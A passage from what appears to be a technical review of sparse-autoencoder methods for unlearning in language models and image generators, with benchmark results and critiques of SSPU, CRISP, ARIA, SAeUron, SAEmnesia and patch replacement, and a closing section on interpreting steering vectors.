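*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPU, a modified version of RMU. SSPU scores each latent by its average squared activity on forget texts and on harmless texts. The directions of the latents most specific to the forget texts span a "relevant" space, and the directions of the latents least active on those texts span an "irrelevant" one. SSPU pushes activations on forget texts towards a random point in the irrelevant space, whereas RMU uses a random direction from the whole space. If the irrelevant space is the line along (0, 1) and the random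 vector is (3, 4), SSPU keeps only (0, 4) and rescales it. It also penalises the part of any weight change outside the relevant space, so that training mostly alters directions connected with the topic.

The researchers tested SSPU on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the cybersecurity questions. The methods they compared it with included gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget texts, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler form of the same idea. They checked for side effects using MMLU, the maths problems in GSM8K, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

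| Accuracy | WMDP-cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 29.1% | 50.9% | 46.4% | 0.8% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 52.4% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| SAE steering, strength −200 | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

SSPU unlearned the most and had smaller side effects than RMU on two of the three tests. It beat RMU in unlearning by 3.2 points, and both methods' scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

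The very poor result for SAE steering is less informative because the researchers steered with a single latent for cyber threats, at a strength that reduced the maths score to zero. This is much cruder than clamping ten latents only where they are active, so the comparison doesn't show that SSPU beats the best SAE-based clamping.

It is also unclear how much the SAE contributes to SSPU. The paper describes the irrelevant space as perpendicular to the relevant directions, but computes the two separately, in a way that does not ensure they are perpendicular. Comparing SSPU with a version that uses random spaces of the same size would show whether the choice of latents matters. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a related approach with two random controls, on models that generate text by filling in masked tokens.

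### Training the model not to activate the latents

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) acts on the latents more directly. It picks latents that are active more often and much more strongly on dangerous texts than on harmless texts from the same field, then fine-tunes the model with LoRA to suppress these latents on dangerous texts. A second loss term keeps activations on the harmless texts close to their original values, and a third does the same for a few example sentences to preserve fluent writing about the subject.

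The comparison methods were RMU and ELM. ELM trains a model to treat the dangerous subject as though it were a harmless one. The researchers tried 200 combinations of settings for each method, chose the best using half of the questions and reported results on the other half. They measured side effects on school and college biology, a harder test than the history and geography questions in Farrell and colleagues' study. A language model rated the fluency of texts about biology from 0 to 2.

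| | WMDP-bio | Harmless biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

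In Llama, CRISP outperformed both other methods on every measure in the table. In Gemma, it unlearned slightly less but kept nearly all of the model's harmless biology knowledge, while RMU lost 6.5 points. Given a harmless opening about how viruses depend on host cells, the model treated with RMU produced disconnected words, while the one treated with CRISP continued in normal sentences.

Ashuach and colleagues combine all measures into an overall score, and CRISP scores higher than RMU and ELM for biology and cybersecurity in both models. But the score gives little weight to forgetting. For biology, the original Llama model, which has unlearned nothing, scores 56.6, compared with 52.5 for RMU and 60.1 for CRISP. For cybersecurity in Gemma, the original model scores 52.6, higher than CRISP's 49.0. The separate measures are therefore a better guide, and they show smaller differences between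 the methods on cybersecurity. In Llama, CRISP lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 41.0% to 29.4%, and ELM lowered it to 30.8%.

Choosing latents by their labels would have been unreliable. Neuronpedia describes one of the latents CRISP selected in Gemma as related to flowers and another as related to financial crises, but the first is also active on text about viral replication and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. Either the labels were incomplete or the SAE had mixed several concepts in one latent. If the SAE had mixed concepts, suppressing the first latent could also affect harmless text about flowers.

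### Making a known person unknown

Yamashita and colleagues use latents to define what forgetting should look like. They build on the known-entity and unknown-entity latents that Ferrando and colleagues found. To make a model forget a person, they train it to treat the person's name like an unfamiliar one. The loss at each layer is

L = Σ max(vᵢ + c, 0) + Σ max(c − vⱼ, 0)

where the first sum covers the known-entity latents, the second covers the unknown-entity latents, and v is a latent's value before the SAE applies its threshold. With c = 1, a known-entity latent at 3 adds 4 to the loss and adds nothing once it falls to −1. An unknown-entity latent at −2 adds 3 and adds nothing once it reaches 1. The training therefore has a definite end point, while gradient ascent can go on making texts less likely until the model breaks down.

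The researchers tested this on 100 real people from the RWKU benchmark and compared it with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, each in three variants. They stopped each method before the model's accuracy on facts about other people fell by more than 10%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method lowered accuracy on questions about the target people from 81.1% to 46.8%, while the best alternative lowered it to 56.9%. In Gemma 2 9B, the method lowered it from 80.1% to 57.1%, and the best alternative to 71.6%. The method clearly did better than the alternatives, but the models still answered about half of the questions correctly.

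The researchers also checked what information the models still held internally, after training each one further to suppress its answers as completely as possible. They converted the activation at the end of a person's name into its 50 highest-scoring words and measured what share were related to that person. Gradient ascent left this share almost unchanged in Llama, although the model no longer gave the right answers. The researchers' own method reduced the share substantially in the middle and later layers. It also changed the known- and unknown-entity latents as intended, but this is weaker evidence because the training had targeted those latents.

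This result may be compatible with Che and Li's finding that individual entity latents have little effect on Gemma's answers, because the two experiments differ. Yamashita and colleagues change the weights and use every latent above a threshold in many layers, so the training may also alter much that these latents only correlate with.

### Two run-time methods from September 2026

Two recent methods again leave the model's weights unchanged. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) treats unlearning as access control. Its method, ARIA, trains a linear detector for the forbidden subject on SAE latents. For each latent, the detector uses the share of tokens on which the latent is active, its highest value so far and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. If the detector's score passes a threshold, ARIA replaces the reply with "I don't know." Otherwise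 the original model answers as usual.

Forbidden knowledge can then leak only when the detector misses a case, and other answers can be damaged only when it raises a false alarm. If the detector misses 2% of forbidden cases, at most 2% can leak. On the cybersecurity questions, ARIA reduced accuracy to 0% in both models tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. NPO, RMU, gradient ascent and a variant of gradient ascent all left accuracy at 25% or higher. ARIA lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 points in the DeepSeek model and 1.4 points in Gemma, less than any of the other methods.

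The 0% comes from always answering "I don't know", since guessing would get a quarter of the answers right. The original models scored only about 32% to 33%, so by the formula above they knew roughly a tenth of the answers. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether ARIA can recognise cybersecurity questions. MMLU covers so many subjects that wrongly refusing harmless cybersecurity questions would hardly lower the score.

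The detector had also learned some accidental cues. One latent behind its false alarms was active on confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget examples. The researchers could trace this error because the detector uses few latents. But they compared ARIA only with methods that change the model's weights, not with a detector trained directly on the activations. Dense probes did well against SAE-based detectors in earlier comparisons, so a dense probe that triggered the same reply might have worked as well.

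ARIA did less well on another benchmark, TOFU, in which researchers teach a model facts about invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. They also train a second model without the facts to be forgotten and use it as the ideal. "Forget quality" measures how closely the treated model resembles this second model. In Gemma 3 1B, ARIA scored 0.01%, while competing methods scored between 1.4% and 3.7%. ARIA's answers also shared less wording with the true answers than the second model's did. A model that was never trained on an author still makes plausible guesses, so a fixed refusal suppresses more than forgetting would.

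In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) argue that ordinary SAEs are the wrong tool for forgetting one person, because they are trained to reduce reconstruction error and do so most by representing whatever varies most. In one Qwen model, the researchers compared the three strongest directions of variation in background text with the three strongest in the forget texts after removing the background directions. The background variation was about 329 times larger. By this measure, explaining 1% more of the background variation reduces an SAE's error about three times as much as explaining all the variation specific to the forgotten authors.

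Their method, SCALPEL, adds a term to the SAE's training. They write many versions of the facts about each author, such as paraphrases, short biographies and translations into other languages and back. The extra term trains the SAE to give all versions about one author similar codes that differ from the codes for other text. While the model runs, SCALPEL subtracts the contribution of the latents specific to the authors to be forgotten. On average, an author's five most selective latents were 24.5 times as active on that author as on the background, compared with 1.9 times for an ordinary SAE.

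In tests on TOFU with three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, SCALPEL kept much more of the models' other abilities than an ordinary SAE did at the same level of forgetting. Zehavi and colleagues describe it only as competitive with RMU and with a form of gradient ascent that also trains on the texts to be kept. The improvement over ordinary SAEs came from using labels during training to specify which concept the SAE should isolate, so the method is no longer unsupervised.

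### Suppressed or removed

How easily the knowledge comes back depends partly on what access users have to the model. If they can reach it only through a company's servers, they can't switch off a filter that runs there, so a run-time method may be enough. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Farrell and colleagues and Zehavi and colleagues both say that their methods leave the knowledge in the weights.

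Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. Farrell and colleagues cite work by Arditi and Chughtai showing that a simple change to the activations restores a significant part of what RMU seemed to remove. Li and colleagues cite several other studies in which apparently forgotten knowledge returned when prompts were reworded or the model was trained a little more. The SAE-based methods have been tested for recovery in quite different ways.

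| Method | Where it acts | Attempt at recovery | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE steering with one latent | Run time | Four kinds of reworded prompt | 33% to 42% |
| SSPU | Weights | The same reworded prompts | At most 25% |
| Making a person unknown, in Llama | Weights | Adversarial prompts | 56.3% |
| CRISP | Weights | Left for future work | Not measured |
| ARIA | Run time | Repeated sampling, reworded prompts, further training | At most 0.25% |

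With reworded prompts, the model steered with one latent was about as accurate as the original model had been on the plain questions (37.6%). SSPU was much more resistant to rewording, and slightly more resistant than RMU. In the experiment with real people, the model answered 37.9% of plain questions correctly but 56.3% of adversarial ones, so a good deal of knowledge was still available. The best rival method, a form of gradient ascent, was only slightly worse, at 58.6% on the adversarial questions.

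ARIA's figures are the lowest, but they measure whether its detector still works. The detector stayed in place during every attempt to recover the knowledge, including the one with further training, and ARIA never removed the knowledge from the model itself.

A more informative test for methods that change the weights would be to train the treated model further and measure how fast the knowledge returns. If it returns much faster than a model without the knowledge could learn it, the treated model's weights still contained a large part of that knowledge. TOFU provides a model for this comparison that never learned about the invented authors.

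## Removing an object from an image generator

When Google DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, it still saw some promise in using SAEs for unlearning in image generators. Early results were very good for artistic styles and weaker for objects such as horses or birds. A study from June 2026 found that SAE latents locate objects well, but removing an object by altering its latents visibly damages about half of the images.

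### How an image generator works and where the SAE goes

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image remains. A text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *Concept Acupuncturist*). A network called the U-Net then removes the noise, guided by the prompt through cross-attention blocks, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Older Stable Diffusion models typically take about 50 denoising steps, while SDXL-Turbo takes one to four. Researchers usually attach the SAE to the output of one cross-attention block. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this output can be a grid of 16 × 16 positions, where each position has a vector of 1,280 numbers and corresponds to a patch of the image. The SAE processes one position at a time, so a latent can be active on the patches that show a dog and inactive on the background.

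### SAeUron: scoring latents and reversing them

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, bypassed each cross-attention block in turn to find the one that mattered most for styles and the one that mattered most for objects. They trained an SAE with 20,480 latents on each of these two blocks, without labels. To find the latents for a concept, they gave every latent a score at each denoising step:

score = mᵢ(with) / Σⱼ mⱼ(with) − mᵢ(without) / Σⱼ mⱼ(without)

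Here mᵢ is the latent's average activity on images with or without the concept, and each sum covers all latents. A latent that accounts for 2% of all activity on pictures of flowers and 0.4% on other pictures scores 0.016. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring latents, one per style and about two per object.

While the model generates an image, SAeUron changes a chosen latent wherever it is more active than its average:

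zᵢ → γ · mᵢ(with) · zᵢ

The multiplier γ is negative. If γ is −20, the average activity is 0.5 and the latent is at 3, its new value is −20 × 0.5 × 3 = −30. Because each latent's direction has length one, this moves the activation by 33 units. Moving it by 3 would be enough to remove everything the latent contributed. A multiplier of −1 worked for every style. For objects, the researchers tuned the multiplier separately and chose values between −1 and −30.

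SAeUron was tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. The benchmark provides a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on these concepts, along with classifiers that recognise them. Removal counts as successful when the classifier no longer recognises the target in an image whose prompt asked for it. The benchmark also measures how often the classifiers still recognise the other concepts, with separate scores for styles and objects. The strongest competing method overall was SalUn, which fine-tunes selected weights.

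| | Target removed | Same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| SalUn, styles | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SAeUron, objects | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SalUn, objects | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron was clearly better for styles and worse on every measure for objects. It could also remove 49 of the 50 styles at once with little loss. But its success depended on the SAE's training data. When the researchers trained an SAE on only half of the styles, SAeUron removed 99.8% of those but only 51% of the others.

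The benchmark can count a ruined image as a successful removal, which matters for the later results. Its classifier must label every image as one of 20 objects, and it will rarely label a grey smear "horse". Cywiński and Deja noticed a related problem when they attacked their own method with optimised prompts. Many attacks counted as successes although the object was still absent, because the classifier's labels were almost random.

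### SAEmnesia: tying each object to one latent

An SAE trained without labels often spreads an object over several latents, so researchers have to search for the right group as well as the right multiplier. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) used labels to prevent this. The researchers started from an ordinary SAE, assigned each concept to its highest-scoring latent and continued training. They added the loss term that logistic regression uses for a positive example, which is low when the assigned latent is strongly active on images with its concept. Another term penalises object latents that rise and fall together with style latents. The labels come from the prompts that produced the images, so obtaining them takes almost no extra work.

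With one latent per concept, only the multiplier needs tuning, which takes 7 trials per object instead of 210. When the researchers removed nine objects one after another, the removal rate was 92.4% with SAEmnesia and 64% with SAeUron. But both methods also damaged the remaining concepts, which the classifiers recognised only 60.9% of the time with SAEmnesia and 48.4% with SAeUron.

For single objects, SAEmnesia averaged 91.5% over the three measures. The researchers report this as a gain of 9.2 points over SAeUron, but they compared it with their own run of SAeUron's released code, which averaged 82.3%. The figures Cywiński and Deja published for SAeUron average 90.0%, which makes the gain about 1.5 points. SalUn scored higher than both, at 94.3%.

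SAEmnesia also doesn't separate similar objects reliably. Dogs and cats shared their most active latent at ten denoising steps in the original SAE, and still did in the main version of SAEmnesia.

### What changing the latents does to the image

The same group later questioned the whole approach in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026). They tested four SAEs: those from SAeUron and SAEmnesia, a G-SAE (a design from language models that also ties latents to labelled concepts), and an existing SAE for SDXL-Turbo. They generated images of the UnlearnCanvas objects with and without the intervention and compared the activations at the block where the SAE is applied. They also used a vision-language model to look for artefacts, such as a large blob that doesn't match the surrounding style, an almost uniform image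 or a ghostly silhouette.

| SAE | Activation values outside the original range | Vectors with a length outside the original range | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without intervention, only 1% to 2% of images had artefacts. The intervention also made some activation vectors about ten times as long as normal. The later blocks of the U-Net never received such inputs in training, which would explain why they produce blobs and blank areas. Weaker multipliers produced better-looking images but often left the object in place.

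The activation figures come from the middle of the range of multipliers the researchers tried. For SAEmnesia this is −15, but the setting chosen for most objects was −5, so its activations probably shift less in actual use. Artefacts may be more common than the table shows. On a subset of 150 images, 18 people found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, while the vision-language model found them in only 39.5%.

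### Replacing patches

Cassano and colleagues then tried using the latents only to find the object. Their method, patch embedding replacement, has three steps, which it repeats at each denoising step:

1. Mark every position where a latent for the object is more active than its average.
2. Extend the marked area by one patch, because information about the object spreads into neighbouring positions.
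3. Replace the activation at each marked position with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same image.

The SAE's decoder plays no part in this, and there is no multiplier to tune. Every replacement is an activation that the model itself has just produced, so its values are normal, although it now sits in an unusual place. (If the latents mark the whole image, the method uses random noise instead.)

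| SAE and method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, multiplier | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron, replacement | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 84.4% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia, multiplier | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 93.5% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE, multiplier | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 89.9% | 43.1% |
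| G-SAE, replacement | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 95.3% | 22.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo, multiplier | 13.9% | 85.6% | not tested | 49.7% | 61.0% |
| SDXL-Turbo, replacement | 14.4% | 86.1% | not tested | 50.2% | 8.0% |

The G-SAE with replacement had the best average, 95.33%. The researchers report this as a 3.82% improvement, meaning percentage points, over SAEmnesia, the best earlier SAE-based method for removing objects. The two methods use different SAEs, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of SAE. With the same SAE, replacement raised the average by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The G-SAE with replacement scored about one point higher than SalUn, a difference roughly equal to the ±1.1 spread the researchers give for their own score.

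The reduction in artefacts was much larger and appeared with all four SAEs. People also preferred replacement. In 1,183 comparisons between SAEmnesia's two versions, they chose it 885 times and the multiplier 42 times. They judged both images bad in 231 of the remaining cases.

### Where replacement falls short

With either method, replacement removed the object from only about 14% of SDXL-Turbo images, so the low artefact rate there is of little value.

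Results also varied between objects. Replacement cut SAeUron's artefacts from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and not at all for humans. The researchers attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. The size of the marked area also affected results. Without the extra one-patch border, replacement with SAeUron's latents removed the object in only 49% of images. With a two-patch border, SAEmnesia and the G-SAE kept fewer of the other objects.

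Replacement offers no clear protection against deliberate attacks. When the researchers added five optimised tokens to the prompt, replacement's removal rate with SAeUron's latents fell to 28.3%, compared with 34.2% for the multiplier. With SAEmnesia's latents, the two methods were almost equal, at 56.2% and 57.5%.

In a test on nudity, the original model's 4,703 images contained 743 detected body parts. SAeUron reduced this to 18 with its multiplier and 21 with replacement. SAEmnesia, which used one latent, reduced it to 47 with the multiplier and 27 with replacement. However, 39.7% of SAEmnesia's images still had artefacts after replacement, down from 98%. Like clamping in a language model, both methods leave the weights unchanged.

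All of these tests used SAE latents to find the object. A linear probe on the same activations might find it as well or better, as dense probes often did on text. The model's cross-attention might also work, since it measures how strongly each patch draws on each word of the prompt. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) already uses it to select the relevant patches when training an SAE. Until someone compares these methods, the experiment is stronger evidence for replacing patches than for using an SAE to choose them.

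### Why a good detector can be a poor control

To locate a horse, a latent only has to be more active on the horse than elsewhere. It can miss some of the horse's patches, because the border covers many of them, and its exact value doesn't matter. Removing the horse by changing the latent is much harder, because the latent's direction would have to contain everything the model uses to draw the horse and nothing it needs for the rest of the picture. As with clamping for WMDP-bio, setting the latent to zero may not be enough, so researchers use large negative values, which produce the abnormal activations.

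Kim and colleagues address latents that several concepts share. When SAeUron was used to remove "dogs in cartoon style", it also damaged flowers in cartoon style. Their method, SAEParate, trains the SAE to give similar codes to images with the same combination of object and style, and different codes to images with different combinations. They report less damage to related concepts, but still multiply the chosen latents by a negative number. They regard the abnormal activations that patch replacement avoids as a separate problem.

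Xiahou and colleagues remove a concept by changing the model's weights. They suppress the concept's SAE latents, calculate the block's resulting output, and fine-tune the block to produce that output without the SAE. On SDXL-Turbo with one denoising step, they report a forgetting rate 36 points higher than the best competing method's, with image quality preserved. But the training targets are altered activations, so fine-tuning on strongly altered ones could still make the block produce abnormal values.

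Results from AxBench and from steering refusal in Phi-3 Mini show a similar gap between detection and control in language models. Linear probes in AxBench also detected concepts well but steered badly, so the gap isn't unique to SAEs.

### Why SAEs misread steering vectors

A related problem arises when researchers use an SAE to interpret a steering vector obtained by another method. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They computed it as the mean difference in Gemma 2 2B's activations across 340 pairs of prompts and passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE. For comparison, they passed in a vector of zeros, which contains no information. The same two latents were most active in both cases, with values of 95.0 and 36.3 for the steering vector and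 89.1 and 35.9 for the zeros.

These values come mostly from the encoder's constant offsets. Ordinary activations share a component regardless of the text, and the offsets cancel it. The steering vector is one average activation minus another, which removes this component, so the offsets have nothing to cancel and activate latents by themselves. The vector is also much shorter than a normal activation, but lengthening it doesn't restore the component.

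SAEs also can't represent a steering vector that works partly by reducing a concept, because latents can't be negative. Of the latents active on prompts with or without the desired behaviour, 51.2% were more active on those without it, so the vector should reduce them. An SAE can only set such a latent to zero, and it may activate an unrelated one instead. For example, if two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the steering vector (−1, 0) only reduces the first. Its overlap with the first is −1, which the encoder turns into zero, but its overlap with the second is 0.8, so the second latent appears to explain the vector. Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of latents like this, with a cosine similarity of −0.82.

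In one study, changing latents gives the image generator activations that did not occur in its training, while in the other, the SAE receives a steering vector, which is an input it was not trained on. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE separately on the activations from each prompt in a pair and subtracting the resulting codes. This keeps every input within the SAE's normal range and allows negative differences, but the result for each pair then contains two reconstruction errors. They had not yet tested whether a vector built this way steers as well as the original.
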